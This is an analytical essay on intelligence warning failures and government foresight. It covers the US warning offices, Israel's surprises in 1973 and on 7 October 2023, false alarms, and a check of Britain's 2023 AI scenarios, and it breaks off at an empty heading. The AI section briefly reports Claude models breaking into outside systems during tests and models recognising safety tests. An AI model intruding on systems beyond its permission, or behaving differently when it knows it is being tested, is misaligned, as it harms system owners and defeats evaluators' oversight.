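The United States has changed its warning arrangements several times. The table lists the surprises that writers on intelligence usually count as failures in each period. Most entries come from Davis. The 1973 war comes from *National Intelligence Warning*, a National Security Agency article, and the last entry comes from Gilmour.

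| Period | Main arrangement | Surprises |
|---|---|---|
| 1950–1975 | Watch Committee and its staff | Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia (1968), Arab–Israeli war (1973) |
| 1975–1978 | Strategic Warning Staff of ten analysts | None listed |
| 1978 to about 2011 | National intelligence officer for warning | Iranian revolution (1979), invasion of Kuwait (1990), Indian nuclear tests (1998) |
| Since about 2011 | No national warning officer | Islamic State's rapid advance in Iraq (2014) |

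The Watch Committee consisted of generals and senior colonels who normally met once a week. Its staff, the National Indications Center, had 25 people, according to *Monitoring of War Indicators*. The committee looked for preparations for an attack on the United States, its forces or its allies. According to *Watchman for All Seasons*, this mostly meant watching the Soviet Union, China and their allies. A memo in the CIA file *The Watch Committee* lists complaints that the centre was more like a committee's secretariat than a warning centre, and that it got some of its information late or unofficially. Critics also disliked the committee's habit of saying only what every agency could accept.

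In March 1975 a staff of ten analysts replaced the centre. They could publish their own interpretation, and their chief could warn the President directly when time was short (CIA, *Changes in the Strategic Warning Mechanism*, 1975). These powers addressed some of the old complaints, but the staff still watched only for military action by the Soviet bloc, China or North Korea. None of these launched a major surprise military action in the next three years, so the new arrangement was hardly tested.

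The clearest gain came in October 1978, when the government created a national intelligence officer for warning, who could deal with threats of any kind anywhere. CIA's *Quo Vadis the Strategic Warning Staff* (1981) reports that the agencies had since issued 31 Alert Memoranda, or warnings for top officials. Of these, 24 concerned places outside the warning staff's usual territory, such as Nicaragua and El Salvador, and would have been missed if the government had watched only that territory. The memo does not count how many of the 31 crises happened, so it is evidence of wider coverage but not of better judgment.

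The warning officer's best-known success was warning of Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. On 25 July 1990, when most analysts still doubted that Iraq would invade, the officer, Charles Allen, put the chance of Iraqi military action above 60%. Iraq invaded eight days later. Allen had much the same evidence as the specialists but did not share their assumption that an invasion was unlikely, which is the best argument for a separate office. The argument is weaker because we don't know how often the office gave similar warnings about wars that did not happen.

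Two years later the DCI Task Force, which heard 47 expert witnesses, reported that White House, defence and congressional staff had praised the warning officer's work as generally ahead of emerging threats. But the task force called the post a token effort without enough support, and concluded that no bureaucratic solution had worked for long. The government's long-range analysis then shrank. Davis thinks that cuts after the Cold War weakened strategic warning much more than tactical warning, and that the response to the September 11 attacks moved still more analysts to tactical work.

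By about 2011 there was no longer a national intelligence officer for warning. Congressional Research Service's *The National Intelligence Council (NIC)* lists 14 subjects and regions that had their own officer, and warning is not among them. In Gilmour's view, governments tend to set up warning units after a failure, then let them fade because surprises continue, leaders lose interest and experts prefer to stay in their own departments. Revival can come quickly, as in July 2012, when the Defense Intelligence Agency announced a "reinvigoration" of strategic warning (Pellerin, 2012).

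Warning did not obviously get worse without the national warning officer. American agencies warned of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine months before it began in February 2022. But they could see an army massing at the border and moving blood supplies forward, and the Defense Department still had a warning staff. We therefore can't infer from this case how well ordinary analysts would do on their own with an unfamiliar threat.

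An improvement would be hard to detect from the record of major surprises. Davis lists five between 1941 and 1990, about 12 years apart on average. If surprises come at random at that rate, there is a 37% chance of going 12 years without one. If a new office halved the rate, the chance would rise to 61%. A quiet decade is therefore only weak evidence that a reform worked. Governments also tend to reorganise just after a failure, when a quiet period is likely to follow whatever they do.

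The political scientist Richard Betts argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that no reorganisation can abolish intelligence failure. The evidence is usually ambiguous, and each remedy has drawbacks. If analysts warn more readily, false alarms teach leaders to ignore them. If an agency appoints a devil's advocate, colleagues come to treat the objections as a ritual. Betts was probably right that reformers should expect modest gains, but one office can still fail much less often than another.

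### Which agency should warn Israel?

In Israel, the argument has been about which agency should be in charge of warning. Roll (2025), in *Who Should Provide Israel with Strategic Warning?*, explains that military intelligence (Aman) has the largest strategic analysis unit and traditionally provides the government's main assessments, including warnings of war. Roll doubts that officers and military culture are well suited to judging political questions. Aman's dominance also makes it harder for other agencies to offer a competing view.

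Five official inquiries have examined this arrangement since 1963. The first two recommended stronger research at the foreign ministry and an intelligence adviser for the prime minister. The second, held after the 1973 war, also recommended an analysis unit in Mossad, the foreign intelligence service. A parliamentary team in 2003–2004 proposed giving Mossad responsibility for strategic and political intelligence and leaving Aman with military intelligence. Governments did not carry out most of these recommendations, which Roll attributes to inertia, Aman's opposition and political leaders' lack of interest. Defenders of the present system argue that Israel's most urgent threats are military and that moving the work would be expensive. Roll wants a future inquiry to reopen the question but does not call for replacing Aman.

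More agencies may not be enough, because a second agency adds little if it starts from the same assumption as the first. Aman alone was responsible for judging Egypt and Syria in 1973. By 2023 it shared responsibility for Gaza with the domestic security service, and both misread Hamas.

### General warnings and specific ones

Erik Dahl disagrees with Wohlstetter about what was missing in 1941. In *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013), he argues that American commanders had plenty of general warning about Japan but too little intelligence about where and when it would strike. Six months after Pearl Harbor, navy codebreakers worked out that Japan was about to attack Midway and roughly when. Admiral Nimitz believed them and had carriers waiting. Dahl concludes that preventing an attack takes precise tactical warning and leaders receptive to it. In an earlier study of more than 170 failed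 terrorist plots against American targets, he found that the authorities usually stopped them through informants, tips and police work, not long-range analysis.

Proctor (2025), in *Contemporary Intelligence Warning Cases*, reviews a book of 16 recent cases and finds that none contradicts Dahl's theory. But one shows a use for general warnings. Strategic warnings that foreign states could obtain critical technology by buying companies had led to a legal framework for intervening. When a firm with Russian connections tried to buy the Norwegian company Bergen AS, the authorities could use that framework to act on the specific warning.

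If Dahl is right, an office that only describes distant dangers will rarely prevent one directly. But it can help get laws, money and intelligence collection in place before a specific warning arrives. Davis therefore wants to judge strategic warning by how much it limits damage, not by how accurate its predictions are. Horizon scans are much like strategic warning, since they list developments without exact dates or places.

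### Nobody kept score

These theories rest heavily on famous events. Davis wrote in 2002 that neither the CIA's analysts nor their critics kept a scorecard of successful warnings, so analysts had to learn mostly from failures. Gentry and Gordon want more study of successes, but three of their four main cases are about states that misjudged a threat or rejected a warning. In the fourth, leaders ignored an accurate warning about Yugoslavia in 1990. The failed plots that Dahl studied are an exception, but they concern terrorism and mostly tactical warning.

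People who search the files after a disaster nearly always find warning signals. To learn whether those signals could have helped, researchers must also search the files from periods when nothing happened. In June 1940, for example, Washington put the army in Hawaii on alert against an attack that never came. A study of December 1941 that left out this earlier alert would make the decision whether to order another one look easier than it was.

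Successful warnings are harder to count than failures because many remain secret, and because an adversary who has lost the advantage of surprise may call off the attack. But ordinary analysts' forecasts, at least, can be scored. In 2014, David Mandel and Alan Barnes published scores for 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports. The analysts distinguished well between events that would happen and events that would not, and if anything, they were underconfident. These results are encouraging for the questions the analysts chose to answer, but they don't cover events the analysts never thought to forecast.

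The 31 Alert Memoranda would be a good starting point for evaluating a warning office, because historians now know how the crises they covered turned out. Evaluators would also need to know which major crises no memorandum mentioned, and what ordinary analysts had written about each crisis beforehand.

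## Why do warnings that arrive in time go unheeded?

On 7 October 2023 Hamas, the armed group that ruled Gaza, attacked southern Israel, killed nearly 1,200 people and took 251 hostage. Israeli intelligence had held a detailed plan of the attack for more than a year. It also had a unit whose job was to challenge accepted assessments, and a list of signs that war was near. Both dated from an earlier surprise, and neither led the army to put its border troops on alert.

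### What Israel set up after 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973, during the fast of Yom Kippur. Israeli analysts had evidence of the preparations but discounted it because of what Israelis still call "the conception". Wagner (2024), in *Israel's Intelligence Failure Prior to 7 October 2023*, explains that the analysts expected Egypt to go to war only to retake all the land it had lost in 1967. Egypt lacked the means to do so, so they concluded that it would not attack. But Bar (2024), in *7 October*, writes that Egypt meant only to hold the banks of the Suez Canal and wait for a ceasefire, and that Israel had information about this plan.

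Days before Egypt attacked Israel in 1973, a junior Israeli officer, Binyamin Siman-Tov, wrote two reports arguing that Egypt's exercises along the Suez Canal were cover for an assault, according to *Israel and the Politics of Intelligence Failure on 7 October* (Jones and Pinfold, 2025). Israeli military intelligence did not change its official assessment in response.

After the war, military intelligence set up a small unit called Ipcha Mistabra, roughly "the opposite is true", to argue against the prevailing view. Military intelligence also adopted a list of war indicators, which analysts were to follow regardless of what they believed about the enemy's intentions.

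By 2023 the unit consisted of one civilian and a few reservists, according to Hanauer and Connell (2024), in *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views*. Bar, a former senior Israeli intelligence officer, says that by then the army had lowered the rank of the unit's commander and mostly ignored the indicators. According to Shapira (2025), in *Early Warning Revisited*, a study on the Israeli military's website, this happened because planners had come to think a surprise invasion very unlikely and expected wars to grow out of escalation that neither side intended. Warning of an attack therefore seemed less important than finding targets.

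### The plan, the analysts and the two papers

Israeli intelligence first learned of Hamas's invasion plan in 2018. In May 2022 it obtained a fuller version, which it code-named "Jericho Wall". The 40-page document described an attack on a sabbath or holiday, in which drones would knock out cameras before fighters overran bases and villages. In July 2022 the intelligence officer of the Gaza Division, which guarded the border, told senior officers that such an invasion was the gravest threat they faced.

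Most of them thought the plan described a force Hamas hoped to build one day. According to Ynetnews' *'Jericho Wall'*, Southern Command's most extreme scenario had several dozen attackers crossing at six to eight points. On the day of the attack, about 5,500 people crossed at 114 points, according to a military count reported by JNS. The army's Operations Directorate discussed the plan only twice in 2022, and the chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, first heard of it after the attack. Some officers who reviewed it did not know that Hamas had been developing it since at least 2018. Jones and Pinfold mention that the makers of *Fauda*, an Israeli television thriller, also found an invasion implausible and had rejected a script in which Hamas stormed the fence.

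People still dispute how much the politicians knew. Jones and Pinfold had seen no evidence that anyone told the politicians of the plan. Ynetnews reports that the 2018 version came to the attention of Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. In an October investigation for the Hebrew site ynet, Bergman and Rubovich (2026) challenged Netanyahu's own 55-page account and reported that the plan had reached him.

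In July 2023 a non-commissioned officer in the signals intelligence unit, known as V., reported that elite Hamas battalions were practising the capture of Israeli villages twice a week in preparation for a real war. A lieutenant colonel replied that it sounded imaginary. Border lookouts reported similar drills, and a commander threatened to court-martial one of them if she kept talking "nonsense". Only two or three junior analysts insisted that Hamas could carry out the plan. Bar describes a sergeant major, apparently one of these analysts, who translated the plan and listed the indicators that would show Hamas was about to use it. On 28 September her superiors agreed to discuss her findings "after the holidays".

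Meanwhile, the head of the devil's advocate unit argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation, because Israel was moving closer to Saudi Arabia and Hamas's Palestinian rivals were recovering. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* reports that he sent papers to military and political leaders on 21 and 26 September, and made the case in person on 26 and 27 September. This account comes from a letter he wrote two months after the attack, and it mentions no predicted date, place or method. His papers therefore seem to have been a good strategic warning, but one that gave a border commander nothing specific to prepare for.

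The army had also asked several "red teams" to question its assumptions about Hamas. They reported at the end of September and largely agreed with the prevailing view that Hamas did not want to escalate. The formal challenge that got the answer right came within about a week of theirs, and a leader who received both had no obvious reason to prefer it.

### The last night

The military's inquiry into the final hours before the Hamas invasion found five warning signs, according to Ynetnews' *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion*. They included dozens of Israeli SIM cards being switched on in Gaza and odd movements among Hamas's rocket units. Officers found an innocent explanation for each, usually that the same thing had happened before. They also thought Hamas might be nervous because leaks from a cabinet meeting had suggested Israel was considering assassinations.

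Michigan Public's *What went wrong?* (2025) reports that agents of Shin Bet, the domestic security service, dismissed the activation of 45 SIM cards because a similar number had come on at the same time the year before. That reasoning was sensible, but the earlier activations may not have been harmless. Ynetnews reports that Hamas first planned to invade during the autumn holidays of 2022 and then postponed, so they may have been preparation for that attack. This is only a possibility, since a later Ynetnews article puts the near misses in the spring.

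At 3.03 am Shin Bet told other agencies that the phones, together with other signs, could point to an attack. Half an hour later the head of Southern Command raised the possibility of a surprise raid, according to Israel National News. Commanders wanted to raise readiness without moving tanks or aircraft, partly to avoid provoking Hamas and partly to avoid revealing how Israel was listening. A small team went south, but Halevi and the head of Southern Command did not change the alert level of the Gaza Division's 671 soldiers. Hamas attacked at 6.29 am and killed 157 of them.

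| What Israel detected | What its officers believed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| The invasion plan, May 2022 | Hamas hoped to build such a force | Held two discussions in the Operations Directorate that year |
| Drills, summer 2023 | Hamas was showing off, except in the view of a few junior staff | Promised a meeting after the holidays |
| Changes in Hamas's situation, late September | Hamas still wanted calm, except in the view of the devil's advocate unit | Nothing known |
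| Five signs on the last night | Probably an exercise or nerves, possibly a raid | Sent a small team and planned more air surveillance for the morning |

Israel's signals unit was not following ordinary Hamas fighters, and Israel had few spies in Gaza, so it missed some things. But the warnings it did have mostly failed at the second and third steps.

### How the warnings lost their force

The belief that Hamas wanted calm had become very hard to disprove. Officers saw the drills as a show. Summer riots along the fence had not changed their minds, and they were reassured when the border went quiet on 6 October. Hamas encouraged the belief by staying out of Israel's clashes with another armed group, Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It even passed Israel intelligence about that group in May 2023.

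A belief like this can also affect which evidence analysts keep and look for. Bar recalls that a former head of the signals unit looked for reports that had contradicted the conception in 1973. He found that analysts had judged most of them unreliable and so never filed them. By 2023 analysts searched a common pool of data for what they needed, instead of waiting for collectors to send them important items. An analyst who was sure that Hamas wanted calm was unlikely to search the pool for an invasion plan.

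Explaining each sign separately hid how much the signs together raised the chance of an attack. Suppose an officer starts the night thinking there is one chance in 1,000 of an attack, and each of five signs is twice as likely before an attack as on an ordinary night. One sign raises the chance to only 0.2%. Five independent signs multiply the odds by 32, which raises the chance to about 3%. If some signs shared a cause, the combined chance would be lower, but still well above what any one sign could justify.

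Low rank made the warnings easier to dismiss. The lookouts were mostly young female conscripts, and several of them blame sexism as well as rank. Jones and Pinfold think both may have played a part but warn against relying on this explanation, because officers also dismissed Hamas's own written plan. The Gaza Division's intelligence officer and the head of the devil's advocate unit had better access but did not succeed either. *Israel is repeating failures that led to October 7, report warns* (Gordon and Rubinstein, 2026) covers claims by the October Council, which represents victims' families, that personnel are still afraid to raise warnings.

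No one was in charge of the response. The inquiry found that some officers had only part of the evidence on the last night, and that an alert would probably have gone out if a single authority had seen all of it. The air force commander was not briefed, and the head of military intelligence did not take part in the overnight assessment. Aides knew something was happening but did not wake the prime minister or the defence minister. Several tasks were on hold until after the holidays, including repairs to broken border cameras and balloons, and the meeting about the sergeant major's findings. The head of the research division in military intelligence was also waiting until then to send the prime minister an emergency letter about the growing risk of war. Each delay was minor, and no one was responsible for noticing that they all ran past the same date.

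### A forecast that nobody wanted

American intelligence agencies gave a much clearer warning in October 1990. Their joint estimate, *Yugoslavia Transformed*, forecast that Yugoslavia's federal system would stop working within a year and that the country would probably break up within two. Slovenia and Croatia declared independence in June 1991, and the break-up roughly followed that schedule. The agencies were less accurate about the violence, as they expected bitter local conflict but thought a full-scale war between the republics unlikely.

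This warning had little effect even though it was the agreed view of the whole intelligence community. Policymakers were busy with Iraq's occupation of Kuwait, German unification and the weakening Soviet Union, and they wanted Yugoslavia to stay together. James Baker, the secretary of state, was still arguing for unity in Belgrade four days before Slovenia and Croatia declared independence.

The estimate also said that the United States and its allies could do little to preserve the country. That may have been true, but it gave busy readers a reason to turn to something else. They could still have prepared for refugees or decided in advance how to treat new states. An estimate that set out those choices might have had more effect.

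### Do false alarms make people stop listening?

In May 1973 Israel's chief of staff put forces on alert and called up some reserves, although military intelligence thought war unlikely. No attack came, and that false alarm made the intelligence chief's doubts about war more persuasive in October.

The best measurements come from weather warnings. About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms. In 2009 Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found that more people died where a larger share of warnings had been false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with 12–29% more deaths and 14–32% more injuries. They adjusted for other differences between places but could not observe whether people had ignored the warnings.

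Surveys that asked people what they did have produced mixed results on whether false alarms make people less likely to act on warnings. Joseph Trainor and colleagues reported in 2015 that people in American counties with more false alarms were less likely to take shelter. In 2019 JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto found no such link among 4,162 residents of the south-eastern United States. These residents thought the warnings were more accurate than they were, and their impressions did not match their own county's record. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter had also found little effect in 1998 among South Carolina residents, after officials had ordered evacuations for two hurricanes that came ashore elsewhere.

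False alarms probably do some harm, but less reliably than in the story of the boy who cried wolf. Officials could react to them more strongly than the public does, because officials hear from the same office repeatedly and pay for each response. No comparable study seems to have measured whether they do.

A 2015 experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn suggests a partial remedy. Participants decided whether to salt a town's roads on the advice of a computer that sometimes raised false alarms. Slightly reducing the false alarms did not significantly affect whether they followed the advice. Telling them the probability of frost led them to follow it more often and make better decisions. Israel's lookouts and analysts had no standard way to communicate probabilities. According to Hanauer and Connell, some only reported what they saw while others confidently predicted an invasion, which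 made each report easier to dismiss.

### When is a doubtful warning worth acting on?

Meteorologists use a simple test called the cost-loss rule. It says to act when

probability of the event > cost of acting ÷ loss that acting would avoid

For example, suppose an army hears that there is a 5% chance of an attack tonight. These figures are invented:

| Response | Cost | Loss it would avoid | Worth doing above |
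|---|---|---|---|
| Wake the garrison and man every post | $1 million | $100 million | 1% |
| Call up the reserves | $100 million | $800 million | 12.5% |

If a warning has a 5% chance of being right, waking the garrison costs $1 million and saves an average of $5 million, while calling up the reserves costs $100 million and saves an average of $40 million. So even though the warning will probably turn out to be wrong, it justifies waking the garrison but not calling up the reserves.

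An army that follows the rule should expect to look foolish, because 19 out of 20 such alerts will be false. Responding to all 20 costs $20 million and saves $100 million on average. Even counting lost trust, waking the garrison is worthwhile in this example unless each false alarm does more than about $4.2 million of damage to later responses.

The rule depends on accurate probabilities. If the true chance is 0.5% rather than 5%, the same 20 alerts cost $20 million and save only $10 million on average. For an event without precedent, nobody can be sure of the probability or the loss, and a warner who claims a large enough loss can justify almost any precaution. The rule is most useful for cheap, reversible steps, because they make sense across a wide range of estimates.

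Israeli commanders may have been right, given what they knew, that an attack was unlikely that night, but they needed to ask whether it was likely enough to justify waking 671 soldiers. One battalion commander, Meir Ohayon, later said that an hour's warning would have let him get his fighters equipped and into position. Secrecy was a real concern, since visible preparations might have shown Hamas how Israel was listening, but the military's inquiry concluded that the army could have raised readiness without giving away its sources.

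Some responses to the earlier warnings would also have required few resources. The devil's advocate's papers could hardly justify keeping extra battalions on the border for months, but they did justify repairing the cameras. The sergeant major was asking only for a meeting.

### Was it only a failure of leadership?

Hanauer and Connell blame the surprise mainly on leaders, who moved resources away from Gaza and would not listen to their analysts. A supporter of scanning could accept this and say that the system found the danger, so the remedy is better leaders.

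By Wagner's test, a surprise was probably an intelligence failure if different intelligence staff or methods might have changed the result, and probably not if different leaders or policies could have changed it. The 2023 attack meets both conditions. A prime minister who distrusted Hamas might have kept more troops on the border, and an intelligence service that had put the plan, the drills and the SIM cards into one assessment might have persuaded the leaders then in office. i24NEWS reports that a later review panel similarly concluded that proper analysis of that night's intelligence could have produced a clear warning.

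Analysts' work is also hard to separate from the influence of the leaders they serve. Jones and Pinfold argue that the agencies deferred to assumptions set by the prime minister's office. Bar thinks analysts censored themselves, perhaps without realising it, to stay relevant and avoid angering politicians. Leaders also decide where an agency looks. After Hamas fired thousands of rockets in 2021, intelligence shifted its focus so far towards rockets that only three people in the Gaza Division still studied Hamas's ground forces.

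The leadership explanation also benefits from hindsight. V. and the devil's advocate were right about Hamas, but, as with the officer who warned about Kuwait, nobody has counted their false alarms. We therefore can't tell whether a reasonable leader should have trusted V. and the devil's advocate more than the red teams.

Even if leaders were entirely to blame, the case for more scanning would be weaker. Suppose an office notices 50% of serious threats and leaders act in time on 10% of those, so the country responds in time to 5% of all serious threats. Better scanning that notices 80% would raise this to 8%. With the original scanning, getting leaders to act on 30% of the threats noticed would raise it to 15%. An organisation in that position would gain more by naming someone who must answer each warning by a fixed date, and by agreeing beforehand on a cheap response that can start without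 convincing anyone.

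## What have government foresight units achieved, including on AI?

Several governments have tried to get warnings heard by putting a permanent foresight unit close to ministers. Foresight includes horizon scanning, but also imagining several futures and working out what each would mean for policy. These units have published many reports and trained many officials, but hardly anyone has measured whether they notice important developments sooner than the ministries around them would have. Britain's 2023 AI scenarios contain enough dated detail for a rough check. The scenarios covered sensible uncertainties but dated several of the biggest changes years too late.

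### How the units are organised

Finland spreads foresight work most widely across its government and parliament. *Anticipatory governance for newcomers* (Heo and Seo, 2021) explains that the prime minister's office issues a report on the future once every four-year electoral term, and that ministries write 12 reviews of their own fields. A parliamentary Committee for the Future examines the government's report and evaluates how well the process worked a year after the report is approved. The committee also runs its own projects and gives new members of parliament practice in long-term thinking.

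One of those projects came close to measuring detection. In 2013 Risto Linturi, Osmo Kuusi and Toni Ahlqvist ranked 100 radical technologies for the committee, and in 2016 Linturi reviewed how the technologies had developed. But as in the ten-year review of the conservation scan, the reviewer had helped write the list and checked only what was on it.

Singapore keeps its foresight work closer to the centre of government. It started a Risk Assessment and Horizon Scanning programme after the 2003 SARS outbreak, and its Centre for Strategic Futures, founded in 2009, is now part of the prime minister's office. The School of International Futures' *Features of effective systemic foresight in governments around the world* (2021) supports the case for foresight by noting that Singapore recovered from the global financial crisis faster and more fully than other countries. This is weak evidence, because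 Singapore also had very large financial reserves and fast-growing trading partners. Despite its long practice of foresight, Singapore was badly surprised in 2020, when COVID-19 spread through crowded migrant worker dormitories. The government later listed its handling of the dormitories among the things it could have done better.

Canada's central foresight unit, Policy Horizons Canada, has done research and trained officials since 2009. A steering committee of deputy ministers, the most senior civil servants, guides its work. OECD's *Foresight and anticipatory governance* (2021) ranks the Canadian system among the world's best established. In 2024 Policy Horizons published a list of 35 possible disruptions, with survey respondents' estimates of how likely each was and how soon it could happen. In a few years, someone could check those estimates against what happened, which isn't possible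 with most foresight reports.

The broadest survey of such work is OECD's *Building capacity in technology horizon scanning*, a 2026 working paper on 129 exercises from 2020 to 2025. It compares how governments scan and highlights technologies such as quantum computing, advanced materials and bioengineering. It also reports that scanners have trouble interpreting early signals and need firmer standards. Fraunhofer ISI, the German institute that helped with the paper, gathered 64 published technology scans in its *Scan of scans*.

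A count of exercises measures activity, and when many scans name the same technology, they may draw on the same sources. But the collection would make a good test of detection, because the scans from 2020 and 2021 came out before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. An evaluator could check how many of them flagged language models and compare that with what AI researchers were saying in the same months.

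### Britain's scanning programme

Britain has had a national foresight programme since 1994 and set up a Horizon Scanning Centre in 2005. In 2013 Jon Day, who chaired the Joint Intelligence Committee, reviewed horizon scanning across government departments. *A Brief Guide to Futures Thinking and Foresight* (Government Office for Science, 2025) still uses his definition of horizon scanning, which covers threats and opportunities beyond the current parliament. In March 2014 the government merged its two central scanning offices into a Horizon Scanning Programme Team.

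A committee of MPs reviewed the results a year later and found plenty of good work in individual departments but no comprehensive understanding across government of the risks the country faced, according to UK Parliament's *Treasury has not learned a key lesson of 2007 crash* (2015). The central team had five people, while its Canadian equivalent had about 25. The National Risk Register, the government's public list of possible emergencies, left out financial crises, so officials did not weigh them alongside dangers such as pandemic flu. The MPs also criticised the response to Ebola in West Africa, because the Chief Medical Officer and the Joint Intelligence Committee had each understood part of the problem but combined what they knew too late.

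The MPs were judging the staffing and coordination of a merged team that had existed for only a year. They did not count how many developments the scanners had caught or missed, and their Ebola example is mainly about sharing information rather than noticing it.

Heo and Seo offer several reasons why British scanning had so little influence. Departments duplicated one another's work, and the reports were often long and badly presented. Officials also wanted conclusive evidence, which a weak signal by definition cannot provide. These explanations are plausible, but Heo and Seo acknowledge that they rated institutions partly on their own judgment. They also write that British scanning disappeared with little trace after 2012, which is hard to reconcile with their account of a new team in 2014.

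In 2024 Parliament's research office, POST, asked hundreds of experts what Parliament might have to deal with in the next five years. Its *Horizon scan 2024* (2024) reports more than 100 major issues, including some that MPs already knew about, such as prison reform, extremism and trust in public institutions. School of International Futures' *Why long term national strategy is mission critical for British democracy* (2026) now argues for a parliamentary Committee for the Future, similar to Finland's.

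The School of International Futures had looked for evidence that foresight changes policy in its 2021 comparison of eight governments. Policy-makers told its interviewers that they valued the work, but the School found it much harder to trace specific policy changes to specific pieces of foresight. The Government Office for Science, which paid for the study, does foresight itself, and the School earns its income from foresight. Neither had any reason to understate the benefits, so their admission that the evidence is limited is quite credible.

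### Planning for the wrong pandemic

Britain's risk register is more structured than most scans. For each danger, officials describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario", then estimate its likelihood and impact. The 2017 register put pandemic influenza among the gravest risks, with 20,000 to 750,000 possible deaths. It listed new infectious diseases separately, with a worst case in which several thousand people fell ill and up to 100 died. COVID-19, a new infectious disease, killed more than 200,000 people in Britain.

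The register's form affected the plans. In its 2011 strategy, the government assumed that nobody could stop a flu pandemic from spreading, so it planned mainly to treat the sick and cope with the dead. Britain therefore entered 2020 with little preparation for mass testing, contact tracing or quarantine. In July 2024 the first report of the UK COVID-19 Inquiry concluded that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. It criticised planners for relying too heavily on a single scenario and paying too little attention to preventing spread, and recommended that they assess a wider range.

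Influenza was a reasonable first guess, since it had caused the pandemics of 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009. But two deadly coronavirus diseases, SARS in 2003 and MERS in 2012, had shown that there were other possibilities. The register was right if scored on "pandemic", but badly wrong if scored on "a new coronavirus kills hundreds of thousands". The second criterion is closer to what mattered, because the type of disease determined which preparations would help.

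### How Britain made its AI scenarios

In 2023, the Government Office for Science prepared several AI scenarios for an international summit on AI safety that November. The office's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) describes the method, which drew on more than 70 experts from universities, industry and government.

The team listed 27 uncertainties and sorted them into five groups: how capable AI would be, who would own and have access to it, how safe it would be, how widely people would use it, and how far countries would cooperate. It then set two extreme outcomes for each group in 2030, which gave 32 possible combinations. For example, big companies could control access to AI, or almost anyone could have it.

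To shorten the list, the team tested each outcome against every other and removed combinations that seemed implausible or incoherent. This step is powerful. If experts decide that two outcomes cannot occur together, they eliminate eight of the 32 futures at once, because the other three uncertainties can still combine in eight ways. Thirteen combinations survived, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and interesting. The team then wrote a story for each:

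- In "Unpredictable Advanced AI", open-source developers release powerful agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) in the late 2020s, causing accidents and attacks.
- In "AI Disrupts the Workforce", capable but narrow systems replace many workers and provoke a public backlash.
- In "AI 'Wild West'", many moderately capable systems, some from authoritarian states, feed fraud and disinformation.
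- In "Advanced AI on a Knife Edge", a large company launches a system with human-level general abilities shortly before 2030, and nobody is sure that it is safe.
- In "AI Disappoints", progress slows and investors lose interest.

Like the first cut in a panel scan, the pairwise test tends to remove surprising futures, because most experts find them implausible. The team partly compensated by adding "wildcards", outcomes it thought possible but unlikely by 2030. One was superintelligence, an AI that improves itself until it exceeds all humans at all mental tasks. The team left any new British policy out of the stories so that officials could test their own ideas against them. It also left out any largely pleasant future.

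The report's cover is dated January 2024, but the government didn't publish it until April 2025. A shorter paper had outlined the five scenarios in October 2023, so the basic ideas were available in time. But the full report lists "key turning points in 2025" for each scenario, and outside readers first saw these after a quarter of that year had passed.

### The 2023 scenarios against events

The turning points are the easiest part to check, and only two of the 15 clearly happened. One was that competition between leading companies sped up development, which was already obvious in 2023. The other, from the "Wild West" scenario, was more specific. AI products from authoritarian states would go on sale around the world in 2025 and attract users with low prices and advanced abilities. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a system that had cost far less to train than competing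 Western systems. The scenario was right about this, but specialists could see it coming too, because the Chinese company Alibaba had been releasing open models since August 2023.

Two more turning points came partly true. In the "Knife Edge" scenario, a major breakthrough in AI design revived confidence in rapid progress. Companies made a roughly similar breakthrough by training models to reason before answering, but this did not require a new design. DeepSeek's efficiency also resembled the low-cost research in "Unpredictable Advanced AI", though in the scenario a war-related chip shortage prompted that research.

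Most of the others did not happen or were too vague to judge. The "AI bust" and brief financial crisis in the "AI Disappoints" scenario were furthest from what happened. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) reports that capital spending by the largest technology firms more than doubled between 2023 and 2025.

Two out of 15 is a harsh score because the five stories contradict one another. A fairer comparison uses the larger developments up to late 2026.

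| Development | Where the 2023 scenarios put it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap, capable Chinese models | "Wild West", from 2025 | January 2025 |
| Agents that work on one problem for days | "Knife Edge", shortly before 2030 | By September 2026 |
| Agents that intrude on other people's systems | "Unpredictable Advanced AI", late 2020s, from open-source developers | By September 2026, from leading companies |
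| Models that recognise safety tests | "Knife Edge", by 2030 | By October 2026 |
| America puts growth ahead of AI safety | In none of the five | 2025 |
| AI solves famous problems in mathematics | In none of the five | 2026 |

Agents came sooner than in any of the scenarios. The most advanced system in the scenarios, in "Knife Edge", could work on one task for days or weeks. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about fluid flow. About 10,000 of its agents had found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). The scenarios did include AI speeding up science, but their examples were vaccines, medicine and energy, not mathematics.

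The safety problems came early too, and some came from an unexpected source. In "Unpredictable Advanced AI", agents built by open-source developers with few safeguards pirate software and hijack other people's computers to finish their tasks. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems. The scenario described the right behaviour but attributed it to the wrong developers. That matters for policy, because a government worried about open-source developers would watch different people from one worried about companies like Anthropic. "Knife Edge" also described evaluators who could not tell whether a model behaved well only because it knew they were testing it. The UK AI Security Institute reported in October 2026 that newer Claude models more often said they were being tested.

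The narratives mostly describe 2030, with little about the years before, so some of their apparent lateness may be vagueness about timing. The report also says that the real future will probably contain elements of all five scenarios. If so, hardly any outcome could count against the set. The scenarios included both a boom and a bust in AI investment, so one of them was bound to be roughly right on that question.

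The scenarios' late dates probably reflect what the experts believed. The report notes that some of them thought the outcomes in "Knife Edge" implausible by 2030. A structured method can usefully combine experts' views, but if nearly all of them expect something in 2029, combining their views cannot produce a forecast of 2026.

### The 2026 rewrite

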